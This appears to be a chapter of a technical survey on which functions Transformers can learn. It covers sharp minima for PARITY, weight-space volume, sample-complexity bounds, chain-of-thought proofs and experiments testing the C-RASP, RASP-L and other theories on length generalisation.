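Adding a start symbol to the input can change what a Transformer can express. In 2020 Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found that Transformers failed to learn balanced brackets nested at most two deep, and argued that soft attention without positional encodings could not express the language. When such a network processes a run of opening brackets, its attention average is the same at every position, so it cannot determine how many there have been. Yang and colleagues point out that a start symbol solves this problem, because the average then changes with each bracket.

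Neither unique hard attention nor soft attention, as an idealisation, expresses exactly the functions that Transformers learn in training. Yang and colleagues argue that unique hard attention is in one sense the more realistic model, since it cannot compute PARITY and Transformers don't learn PARITY in practice. But it cannot compute MAJORITY either, and Strobl and colleagues cite experiments in which Transformers do learn MAJORITY. Soft attention can compute both functions with suitable weights, including PARITY, which Transformers don't learn in practice.

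The classes also do not rank tasks by how hard they are to learn. Brackets with a limit on nesting form a star-free language, well inside $\mathsf{AC}^0$, while brackets without a limit lie outside it. Yet in the 2020 experiments the models learned the unlimited language almost perfectly and generalised poorly on nesting limits of two or more. Another group reported good results on limited nesting with $i/n$ as the positional encoding, though it scored its models more leniently. A proof of expressivity only has to show that one suitable setting of the weights exists. Whether gradient descent can find such a setting needs a different kind of proof. The Chiang and Cholak network, for example, depends on exactly coordinated weights across several heads and hidden units.

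## Proofs about what gradient descent can learn

Some theorists study what training can find by describing the shape of the loss near a solution, or by working out how much of the weight space the solutions fill. Others calculate how many examples a learner needs. A few analyze gradient descent itself, but so far they can do this only for heavily simplified Transformers.

### Why PARITY has sharp minima

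By Hahn's 2020 argument, the effect of flipping one input bit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ unless the weights grow or layer normalisation magnifies the difference. Hahn and Rofin measure the magnification at position $i$ by

$$N_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{var}(y_i) + \varepsilon}}$$

where $y_i$ is the vector just before normalisation. The factor is large when the entries of $y_i$ are nearly equal. For each layer they take the largest value of $1 + N_i$ over all positions, and they multiply these values across the layers to get $\text{Blowup}(x)$, the most that normalisation can magnify a difference on the string $x$.

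Their first result is a lower bound on the blowup. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that vanishes for long inputs, it is

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\text{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the weights. For PARITY the right-hand side is $\sqrt{n}$, so the blowup has to grow with the input length unless the weights do. For MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity is itself proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, the right-hand side stays constant. MAJORITY does need a growing blowup on nearly tied strings, but these make up a shrinking share of all strings.

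A small random change in the weights can sharply reduce a large blowup. Suppose a layer has a normalisation factor of 1,000 because the entries of $y_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.001. If a random change in the weights shifts the entries by about 0.01 in different directions, their standard deviation rises to about 0.01 and the factor falls to about 100. That may be enough for short inputs, but as the input length $n$ grows, PARITY requires a larger factor than the altered network can produce. A smaller change in the weights only raises the input length at which the network fails.

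Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about sharpness, the average squared change in the output when every weight moves by a random amount:

$$\text{sharp}_{\rho,n}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho}\,\big(T(\theta + \Delta, x) - T(\theta, x)\big)^2$$

For a network with outputs of $\pm 1$ and $d > 12L$, where $d$ is the width and $L$ the number of layers, they prove that

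$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\,\liminf_{n \to \infty}\,\text{sharp}_{\rho,n}(\theta) \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{as}_n(f)}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

The width condition is easy to meet. The language model LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. For PARITY, the first term on the right is 1, and the second is negligible in a wide network. Replacing the network with one that always outputs 0 also gives a squared change of 1, so the altered network is on average no better than this constant one.

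The length goes to infinity first, with the size of the perturbation fixed, and only then does the perturbation shrink. This order matters because, at any single length, a small enough perturbation may do no harm, but none is small enough for every length. So even if gradient descent came extremely close to a network that computes PARITY at all lengths, the network it reached would probably fail to generalise to long enough strings.

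The theorem concerns very long inputs, so Hahn and Rofin tested it on short ones. They trained Transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured the sharpness of the solutions. For PARITY, sharpness rose steadily with length. For MAJORITY, FIRST and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In the 25-bit PARITY runs, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so the measurements don't show how often training finds a solution.

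The theorem also suggests that if training tends to end in flat minima, it should favour functions of low sensitivity when several functions fit the data. Hahn and Rofin labelled all 1,024 ten-bit strings at random, trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and recorded the networks' outputs on all 1,024. The functions the networks learned were less sensitive than the random labellings. New networks trained to compute these learned functions also reached flatter minima than networks trained on the original random labels.

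This theory does not yet prove that training fails. Hahn and Rofin point out that they analyse the loss landscape and leave the training dynamics open. The conclusion that gradient descent will miss a sharp minimum also depends on the empirical observation that it tends to find flat ones. They also assume an unmasked network with a single output, while language models use causal masks and produce sequences. Average sensitivity gives every bit string equal weight, but real text is not uniformly distributed. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) classifies a task as hard under this theory if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$, and uses "easy" to mean only "not hard". That reading is right because the theorem does not guarantee that a network will learn a function of low sensitivity.

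Within these limits, the theory also applies to problems other than PARITY. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies the same linear growth of sensitivity in multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. Multiplication and finding a median are in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so the circuit bounds of the previous section don't explain why they would be hard for a Transformer.

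### How much of the weight space a function fills

A minimum that small perturbations destroy should also be hard to find by chance. Kövér and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind about what a network computes when all its weights are drawn at random from a bounded region.

With $\varepsilon > 0$ in layer normalisation, Hahn's $1/n$ bound applies, so on long enough inputs the network cannot compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin. This rules out MAJORITY and FIRST as well as PARITY, so the bound doesn't distinguish between them. Kövér and colleagues therefore concentrate on $\varepsilon = 0$, where the blowup has no upper limit.

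For that case they prove that, with probability 1, a random Transformer has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length $n$. PARITY has no such strings, so the weights that compute it at arbitrarily large lengths have measure zero, which means that a random draw has probability zero of hitting them. The same goes for FIRST and for the parity of any fixed set of bits. MAJORITY has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights computing MAJORITY fill a positive volume.

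The proof depends on how rarely a random vector has nearly equal entries. The last bias vector in a layer's MLP is added to the sum just before normalisation. If this bias is drawn at random with everything else in the layer fixed, the standard deviation of the summed vector falls below a small number $s$ only when that vector lands in a thin tube around the line of vectors whose entries are all equal. The tube is thin in $d-1$ directions, so the probability of this is at most a constant times $s^{d-1}$.

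Let $s = n^{-\zeta/(2L)}$, with $\zeta$ slightly below 1. Outside the tube, one layer magnifies differences by at most about $n^{\zeta/(2L)}$, and $L$ layers magnify them by at most a constant multiple of $n^{\zeta/2}$. The influence of one bit is at most a constant times the product of the blowups on the original string and on the string with that bit flipped, divided by $n$. This is at most a constant multiple of $n^{\zeta - 1}$, which tends to zero, so on long inputs no single flip can move the output across the margin.

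It remains to count the strings for which this works. For one string, the chances of failure over all positions and all $n$ possible flips add up to roughly $n^{2-(d-1)/(2L)}$. The chance that any of $K$ strings fails is at most $K$ times that. With $K = n^{(d-1)/(2L)-5}$, this bound is about $n^{-3}$, so its sum over all lengths is finite. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that failures occur at only finitely many lengths.

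This preference for insensitive strings comes from the architecture, not just from the fact that most functions have such strings. Kövér and colleagues calculate that a function chosen by tossing a coin for every input has at least one string of sensitivity zero with probability about 0.63. For a random Transformer, the probability tends to 1.

The theorem is much less useful at practical lengths. For a network with $d = 256$ and $L = 4$, the exponent is 26.875. Since $n^{26.875}$ is larger than $2^n$, the total number of strings of length $n$, until $n$ is about 207, the guarantee cannot apply to shorter strings. With LLaMA 7B's width and depth, it cannot apply below a length of about 535. The proof doesn't give the length at which the guarantee starts to apply, and it may be much larger than these minimums.

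Kövér and colleagues trained Transformers on 100-bit strings. Every model learned FIRST and MAJORITY perfectly, while the models trained on PARITY did not reach the right sensitivity profile. They acknowledge that the result for FIRST applies only to sufficiently long inputs. At any one length, a network that computes FIRST with some margin still computes it after a slight change in the weights, so the solutions have positive volume. They have measure zero only when the same weights have to work at ever greater lengths. To explain why training finds FIRST and misses PARITY at 100 bits, we would need to compare how fast the two volumes shrink as inputs get longer, and the theorem doesn't give these rates.

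The main proof also simplifies by drawing the random weights uniformly from a bounded region. A version for Gaussian weights requires a far smaller variance than the usual initialisation, though Kövér and colleagues believe they can extend it. The theorem is about random weights, but training changes them. Kövér and colleagues argue that a Bayesian learner, which starts from the same distribution and updates it on data, can never give positive probability to a set of measure zero. Gradient descent isn't exactly Bayesian, so the theorem doesn't establish that PARITY and FIRST are "provably unlearnable", as they describe them.

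### How many examples are enough

Sample-complexity bounds assume that a learner has already found weights that fit the training data, and limit how many examples are needed for those weights to be likely to work on new data. In 2022 Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved such a bound for Transformers with limits on the size of their weight matrices. A single attention head of this kind can represent a function that depends on a few positions in a long input, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This is consistent with how easily Transformers learn FIRST. As Hahn and Rofin note, it doesn't show that PARITY is hard, because a bound on the examples needed for some functions doesn't determine which functions a Transformer tends to learn.

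C-RASP offers a way to extend such bounds from sparse functions to counting programs. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) considers a function that a small "teacher" Transformer computes by running a C-RASP program. A larger "student" Transformer contains a copy of the teacher if some of its weights match the teacher's and others are zero, so that the surplus parts don't interfere; the remaining weights can have any value. If $M$ weights must match the teacher's or be zero, and each weight has $Q$ possible values, a random student computes the right function with probability at least $Q^{-M}$.

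The learner in the theorem draws random weights until it finds a network with no errors on the training set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this network's error on new data is below $\eta$ if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\eta}\left(M \log Q + 3 \log \frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

When the teacher has a fixed size, only about $Ld$ of the student's roughly $Ld^2$ weights are constrained, so counting every weight would give a much worse bound. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues work through the example of balanced brackets of one type.

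The proof relies on guess-and-check, which would take too many guesses to run in practice. Suppose 1,000 weights must each take the right one of 16 values. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 28,000 examples are enough, but the guaranteed chance of a correct guess is only $16^{-1000}$, or one in $2^{4000}$. The bound shows that the data suffice to pick out a good network, but it leaves open whether gradient descent can find one. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyse only networks with one head per layer, and they report no experiments.

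Lintilhac, Shaikh and Hahn, in *A Spectral Perspective on Generalization in Transformers*, assume a learner closer to gradient descent, one that minimises the training loss plus penalties for large weights and for sharpness. They write the target as a weighted sum of parities over small sets of positions, and call the size of the largest set its degree. Then they build a small Transformer that computes this sum in a flat minimum. The learner's solution must do about as well on the penalised objective, so it must also be fairly flat, and flat solutions with small weights generalise. The resulting generalisation bound gets worse as the degree rises. The network has two attention layers with one MLP between them and no layer normalisation. The bound includes a term for the effect of perturbing the weights, which is so large that older bounds based on the size of the weights can be better. The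 main assumption is again that the learner succeeds in minimising its objective.

### Targets that depend on many tokens at once

Gradient descent can fail even when a few dozen examples determine the answer. Take the parity of an unknown set $A$ of $k$ bits out of $n$. If the bits are $\pm 1$, this is the product $\chi_A(x) = \prod_{i \in A} x_i$. Under squared loss, the derivative with respect to a weight $w$ is

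$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(T - \chi_A)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[T h] - \mathbb{E}[\chi_A h], \qquad h = \frac{\partial T}{\partial w}$$

The set $A$ appears only in the last term. On uniformly random inputs, parities over different sets are uncorrelated, which limits how strongly $h$ can correlate with all of them together:

$$\sum_{A} \mathbb{E}[\chi_A h]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[h^2]$$

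There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets, so for a typical set the squared signal is at most $\mathbb{E}[h^2]/\binom{n}{k}$. If 20 of 40 bits matter, the denominator is about 138 billion. A gradient estimated from far fewer examples than that contains almost no information about $A$. An algorithm that solves linear equations could find $A$ from only a few more than 40 examples.

Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a more general measure, the globality degree, in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give a non-negligible amount of information about the answer. In one of their tasks, the input lists the edges of a graph that forms either one loop of $2n$ points or two loops of $n$ points, and the model has to tell whether two given points are on the same loop. Fewer than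 $n$ edges cannot close a loop, so they reveal nothing about the answer, and the globality degree is at least $n$. Abbe and colleagues argue that Transformers cannot efficiently learn tasks with a high globality degree from scratch. They support this with experiments and prove it only under additional assumptions.

The sensitivity theory and the globality measure disagree about PARITY. The globality measure takes token counts as given, and the number of ones determines the parity of the whole string, so PARITY has a globality degree of zero. The gradient argument doesn't apply either, because only one set contains all the bits. Yet PARITY has the highest possible average sensitivity. The parity of an unknown half of the bits is hard by both standards. A Transformer may therefore struggle with the two tasks for different reasons. When the half is unknown, the gradient barely indicates which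 bits matter. PARITY depends on every bit, so training doesn't have to find the relevant ones, but the solution is a sharp minimum.

### Following gradient descent through one layer

To prove that training succeeds, a theorist has to track the weights from their starting point to the end, and so far this has required very simple networks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, train a one-layer Transformer to imitate a teacher of the form

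$$f^*(X) = \sigma(V^* X S^*)$$

Each column of the input $X$ is a token vector. The matrix $S^*$ averages the tokens at $K$ fixed positions, $V^*$ applies a linear map to the average, and $\sigma$ is the identity, the ReLU function $\max(0, z)$ or a leaky ReLU. Different choices of $S^*$ and $V^*$ give a convolutional layer with average pooling, a graph convolution on a graph where every node has the same number of neighbours, or a function that reads only one position. This last function is close to FIRST, but takes vectors of real numbers instead of bits.

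Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent recovers both $V^*$ and $S^*$, and that after $t$ steps the loss exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to $1/t$, with matching upper and lower bounds. Softmax can put all its weight on one position only in the limit of infinite scores, so the network keeps getting closer to the position-reading teacher without reaching it. This approximation is good enough at a fixed length. The result is consistent with Kövér and colleagues' theorem that exact solutions to FIRST vanish as inputs get longer.

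The proof relies on several simplifications:

| Simplification | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Attention scores depend only on position | The network cannot decide where to attend from what the tokens are |
| One matrix replaces the separate key and query matrices | The path of training can differ from that of a standard Transformer |
| Token vectors are independent and Gaussian | The theorem doesn't cover training on discrete or correlated tokens such as text |
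| Training uses the exact average loss over the distribution | The proof gives no number of training examples |

To justify position-only attention, Zhang and colleagues trained a one-layer network without this restriction on the same teachers. The extra blocks of weights barely moved from their initial values, which supports the simplification for these tasks, where the relevant positions never change. The teachers are also too simple to compute parity, because each output applies $\sigma$ to one linear function of the input, and no such function computes the parity of even two bits. Other one-layer convergence proofs concern in-context regression.

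### Why intermediate steps make PARITY learnable

A model that writes down the parity of each prefix computes many insensitive functions instead of one sensitive one. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the input is, and that the same is true when simulating any finite-state machine. Their theorem therefore no longer implies that the minima are sharp. When they trained a Transformer to write the prefix parities, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

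Average sensitivity explains this improvement better than Kövér and colleagues' volume theorem does. Each step is a parity of two bits, which has no string of sensitivity zero, so the theorem puts it in the same measure-zero category as PARITY. Lintilhac and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to Hahn and Rofin's from their own bound, because the degree falls from $n$ to 2 and the guarantee on new data becomes much better.

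Unlike these results, *Transformers provably solve parity efficiently with chain of thought*, by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki, follows the training process, for the parity of an unknown set of $k$ bits. Kim and Suzuki arrange the calculation as a tree, in which each intermediate token is the parity of two earlier ones. This helps because 40 input positions form only 780 pairs, compared with 138 billion sets of 20, so the gradient signal that identifies the right pair is strong enough to measure.

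Kim and Suzuki prove that without supervision of the intermediate steps, any gradient-based method with finite precision needs very many updates to learn parity. With supervision, and with the correct earlier steps supplied during training, their one-layer Transformer learns it in a single gradient update. If the model has to generate the earlier steps itself, it can still learn efficiently with additional data that lets it check them. In this architecture, attention depends only on position and the MLP is a fixed function that computes the parity of the pair it receives, so gradient descent has to learn only where to attend.

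In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues studied how many examples a Transformer needs to learn parity. In their setting, it needs exponentially many without a chain of thought and polynomially many with one, although it can express the function in both cases. According to them, the chain helps because each of its steps depends on very few earlier tokens, which lets attention concentrate on those tokens.

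PARITY lies within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so these theorems don't show that training can acquire the extra power a chain of thought gives in principle. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that it can for a task called LEGO in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. The input is a list of clauses, each giving one variable's value as an action on another's, and the model writes out the values in order. In the simplest version, the values are $+1$ and $-1$ and each action keeps or flips the sign, which is PARITY in another form. If the actions are shuffles of five objects, the task includes the shuffling problem from the previous section, which no fixed-depth Transformer can solve in one pass unless $\mathsf{TC}^0 = \mathsf{NC}^1$.

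A one-layer Transformer trained by gradient descent provably learns to solve LEGO problems of a constant length. Whether it can also solve much longer ones depends on the actions involved. It can if exactly one action leads from any given value to any other, as with rotations of a dial. If many actions can have the same effect on a given value, as with shuffles acting on single objects (24 of the 120 shuffles of five objects move the first object to the second place), the network generalises only to lengths within a constant factor of those in training. Huang and colleagues prove that it can then extend its range by repeatedly training on its own solutions to longer problems. In their experiments, a model that began with five-step problems then trained on its own answers at 10, 20 and 40 steps.

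The set-up removes much of what makes such tasks difficult in ordinary text. Each clause is a single unit with separate slots for its variables, action and value, so the network doesn't have to parse it. The symbols' embeddings are all perpendicular to each other, and no variable appears twice in a chain. The theorem holds as the vocabulary grows without limit. The network has no positional encoding and finds the next clause by matching variable names.

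All these proofs also assume that someone knows the right intermediate steps for the initial training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues show that a scratchpad can overcome high globality when it is trained on well-chosen steps, but not when its contents are unsupervised. Even with supervision, some correct sequences of steps work only on inputs like those in training.

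## Training small Transformers to test the theories

Most expressivity theorems cover inputs of every length. No experiment can do that, but researchers can train a network on short inputs and test it on longer ones. The network will fail on the longer inputs if it has learned a shortcut that works only on short ones, but it may succeed if it has learned a general procedure.

### The RASP-L conjecture

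*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule for predicting which tasks pass this test. The rule uses RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, the programming language introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021). Each line of a RASP-L program compiles into at most one Transformer layer. Programs can't contain loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers.

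According to the conjecture, a Transformer that does almost perfectly on its training distribution is likely to handle longer inputs if

1. a single causal Transformer can compute the right next token at every input length,
2. a short RASP-L program describes that computation, and
3. the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere.

The underlying idea is that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data. Zhou and colleagues call this a toy model and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the compiled program.

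RASP-L programs can check which of two positions comes first and move to the next or previous one, but they can't halve a position or add two together. A Transformer can do such arithmetic for any one input length, but position vectors that support it for 20 tokens may not work for 50.

Transformers generalised to longer inputs on four tasks with short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. A model trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect at 100. Transformers failed on three tasks for which Zhou and colleagues had no short program: addition, parity, and copying a string with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once inputs were five tokens longer than in training. When no symbol repeats, a model can copy a string by finding the last symbol it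 wrote in the original and writing the one that follows. Repeated symbols make copying harder because the same symbol appears in several places, so the model has to keep track of its position.

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to make hard tasks easier. They put matching letters before the digits in addition problems, so the model could find a digit by its label, and had it write the answer from the last digit to the first. Most models trained on more than 40 digits solved 50-digit problems with the longest possible chains of carries, but none did with the labels alone. A similar change, with written intermediate steps, worked for parity. These results are stronger evidence for the conjecture than the original seven tasks, because the length of the program predicted the effect of each change.

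The conjecture was still hard to test rigorously. Nobody had fully defined RASP-L, so failing to find a short program did not prove that none existed.

### A guarantee in the limit

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the conjecture into a theorem about C-RASP, the counting language introduced earlier. The paper added two kinds of positional information to C-RASP: periodic relations, which can express facts such as "this position is even", and local relations, such as "this is the previous position".

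The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each $n$, the learner picks a Transformer with room for $n$ tokens that matches the target on every input of length up to $n/2$. Among those that match, it picks one that nearly minimises a measure of complexity. The measure includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights, along with a penalty on attention scores that depend on position:

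$$\sum_{\text{heads}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(p(1)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,p(j)\big)^2$$

If the target has a C-RASP program with periodic and local relations, there is some length $N_0$ such that, for every $n > N_0$, any Transformer the learner picks by fitting inputs up to length $n/2$ is correct on all inputs up to length $n$.

The proof works by elimination. Because the target has a program, the complexity of the chosen networks stays bounded, and only finitely many algorithms fit within the bound. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs reach that length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

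To show that a task has no such program, Huang and colleagues split the input in half and work out how much information about the first half is needed to process the second. If the task has a program, a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough, because attention passes on little more than counts. Copying an arbitrary string requires every symbol of the first half, so it has no program, and addition has none for the same reason. Huang and colleagues also prove that PARITY has no program.

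Huang and colleagues then trained Transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They had found programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that the other four had none. The Transformers generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. The researchers had chosen the training settings partly by performance at lengths up to 100, which already favoured some generalisation.

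The theorem doesn't give the value of $N_0$. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for networks with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length in general. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether two C-RASP programs always agree, by checking every string up to that length, but that problem is undecidable. For Transformers with fixed precision a bound does exist, but it is exponential. An experimenter therefore can't use the theory to determine whether 50 tokens are enough. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) extends the guarantee to C\*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP for which the idealised training can also increase the vocabulary.

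### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), C-RASP very closely characterises the tasks on which Transformers generalise to longer inputs. Awni Altabaa, Tobias Schnabel and Kiran Tomlinson compare C-RASP with six rival theories in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. Four of the six have come up already: star-free languages, $\mathsf{AC}^0$, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and sensitivity.

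The other two measure communication. Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats a Transformer as a network of machines, each with too little memory to hold the whole input. In every round, the machines can do any computation on the data they hold, then exchange a limited amount of data. A task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough. The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) splits the input at an arbitrary point and lets only a short summary of the first part, plus a few tokens selected from it, reach the second. A task is easy if the summary's size and the number of selected tokens can stay constant as inputs grow. MAJORITY is hard under BAPO because the count of ones needs more bits as the string gets longer.

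Altabaa and colleagues worked out whether each theory makes each of 19 tasks easy or hard, proving new results where the literature had none. The tasks include Boolean functions, looking up a symbol by its position, addition, balanced brackets and questions about graphs. They then ran three sets of experiments:

| | Same size in training and test | Longer inputs in the test | Pretrained language models |
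|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 layers, width 256, rotary positional encoding | 27 configurations: 3 sizes × 9 positional encodings | 5 models, reasoning disabled |
| Training | One size at a time, from 8 to 256 | Sizes 8 to 32 together | None on the task; 3 solved examples in the prompt |
| Largest test size | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| Task counts as easy if | One of 25 runs reaches 90% at size 256 | One run reaches 90% at every tested size | One model reaches 90% at size 128 |

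The 25 runs cover every combination of five random seeds and five training set sizes, from 256 to 65,536 examples. On most tasks, the 90% threshold applies to accuracy rescaled so that the best constant answer scores zero, so a model must get 95% of answers right to reach it on a balanced yes-or-no task.

### How well the theories predicted the results

The agreement counts put C-RASP first in all three sets of experiments:

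| Theory | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| $\mathsf{AC}^0$ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

Sensitivity has shorter columns because it applies only to some of the tasks.

The counts look less impressive beside a simple baseline that calls every task hard, which would match 11, 10 and 15 outcomes. This baseline would beat $\mathsf{TC}^0$ on tasks of the same size, and every theory on language models. C-RASP beats it in both experiments with small Transformers, but only by five tasks in the first and three in the second. The 19 tasks are also not independent tests, because they overlap heavily (three are versions of the same induction task).

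A low count doesn't refute a theorem either. All nine of $\mathsf{TC}^0$'s misses in the first column are tasks in the class that the trained networks failed to learn. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is an upper bound, so it doesn't imply that the networks would learn every task in it.

The small Transformers learned MAJORITY at every size and generalised to longer strings, although it is hard according to the theories based on star-free languages, $\mathsf{AC}^0$ and BAPO. These theories assume that a head selects a few positions, but the trained networks evidently combined information from the whole string.

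C-RASP has the opposite weakness. Its counting heads weight all earlier positions equally, so they can't select a position by its content. Two of its three wrong predictions in the first column are for retrieval tasks that are hard in C-RASP but that the networks learned. In INDEX, the network looks up the symbol at a given position. In one-hop induction, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and returns the symbol that followed it.

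### The cost of retrieval by counting

*Counting Like Transformers* proves that C-RASP can simulate any fixed-precision softmax Transformer without positional encodings. The simulation keeps separate counts for every possible query vector, so the program can be exponentially larger than the Transformer. Altabaa and colleagues prove that this exponential increase is unavoidable for some tasks.

In their task, the input lists all $L = 2^m$ keys of $m$ bits, each with a value of $+1$ or $-1$. A query then names one key, and the network has to return its value. A C-RASP program reads the list before it reaches the query, and only its counts carry information forward. With $s$ counts, each between 0 and $L$, it can reach at most $(L+1)^s$ different states. There are $2^L$ ways to assign the values, and the program has to tell them all apart, since any key could be the one in the query. So

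$$(L+1)^s \ge 2^L, \qquad s \ge \frac{L}{\log_2(L+1)}$$

A softmax head can wait for the query and then look for the matching key. Write the bits of each key as $\pm 1$ and let the attention score be $\tfrac12 \ln(3m)$ times the dot product of the query and the key. Every bit on which they differ then divides the weight by $3m$. Compared with the matching key, all the wrong keys together receive a weight of

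$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}\binom{m}{t}\frac{1}{(3m)^t} = \Big(1+\frac{1}{3m}\Big)^m - 1 \;\le\; e^{1/3} - 1 \approx 0.40$$

The wrong keys together contribute less to the head's output than the right key does, so the output has the correct sign. The network needs a width of $m+2$. For 20-bit keys that is 22, while a C-RASP program needs at least 52,429 counts.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained networks on this task with keys of two to six bits. Networks with ordinary attention reached 100% accuracy in every run, while those limited to equal attention weights fell to about 55% at six bits, even with four layers and a width of 256. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because a C-RASP program can solve the six-bit task with 64 counts, and a width of 256 should leave room for them. Altabaa and colleagues accept that learning may have been part of the difficulty.

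The theorem doesn't explain C-RASP's miss on one-hop induction either. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the miss to the lack of content-dependent attention, but the task uses only four symbols, so a program could keep a separate count for each. Their proof instead shows that a C-RASP program for the task would yield another that detects two $b$'s with only neutral symbols between them, and Huang and colleagues' results rule out such a program. C-RASP can count earlier matches, but it can't pick out the latest one. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) finds the same limit in C-RASP with positional relations, which can express retrieval from the first occurrence of a repeated symbol but not from the last.

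### Failures of learning and failures of expressivity

If one run solves a task at size 256, the architecture can express the task at that size. A failed run is harder to interpret, so Altabaa and colleagues look for signs that training caused the failure.

On PARITY, the networks failed even on their training data. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so each appears about 256 times in a training set of 65,536 examples. Training accuracy was still between 49.7% and 59.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. A four-layer network should easily represent a function of 256 strings, which suggests that the failure was in learning. PARITY lies outside the star-free languages, $\mathsf{AC}^0$ and C-RASP, which is consistent with the networks' difficulty, but those limits concern unbounded lengths and can't explain failure at eight bits.

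Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to explaining the failure at eight bits. But the sharpness theorem also concerns very long inputs, and some of Hahn and Rofin's networks learned PARITY even on 25 bits. The eight-bit failure must therefore depend partly on the training procedure, which was 2,048 updates at a fixed learning rate.

In the edge existence task, the input lists the edges of a graph and then names two points, and the network has to decide whether an edge runs from the first to the second. Networks trained only on the final answer failed. When Altabaa and colleagues also labelled each edge as a match or not, the networks solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%. But this version also puts the query before the list, so a causal network can compare each edge with the query as it reads, which it can't do when the query comes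 last. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra labels from that of the new order.

On addition, accuracy varied widely between seeds and improved with more data, which again suggests a learning problem. So a task may sometimes be called "hard" only because the training budget ran out. Similarly, networks could look up two or three bits and combine them with AND or OR only up to sizes between 16 and 64, but Altabaa and colleagues expect more data to help.

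Counting only the best run creates the opposite problem, because it can make a function look learnable when most runs fail. A function is learnable only if training succeeds nearly every time. For example, the parity of a few fixed bits in a longer string counts as easy in these experiments, although at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size from 64 upwards.

The experiments on inputs of the same size also used a single architecture. Its networks solved unbounded brackets of one type up to 64 pairs but no further, even when they trained on longer strings. In the length tests, one run of a network with half the width and no positional encoding succeeded at 256 pairs after training on at most 32. So the earlier failure did not reflect a limit on Transformers in general.

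### Why positional encoding matters so much

The best positional encoding depended on the task. Of the nine options Altabaa and colleagues tried, only using no encoding, together with a start symbol, worked for unbounded brackets. Relative encodings, in which attention depends on the distance between two tokens, worked for one-hop induction. Sine and cosine encodings worked for looking up a symbol by its position when that position was always among the first 20.

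These results make sense given what each task needs. To count brackets, a network needs equal attention scores, which stay equal at any length if there are no positional encodings. With positional encodings, the network has to learn to cancel out the effect of position, and training on short inputs only teaches it to do so for short distances. For one-hop induction, a network has to attend more to recent matches than to old ones, which is easier if attention scores depend on distance. Sines and cosines help the network look up position 7 because that position has the same vector in short and long inputs.

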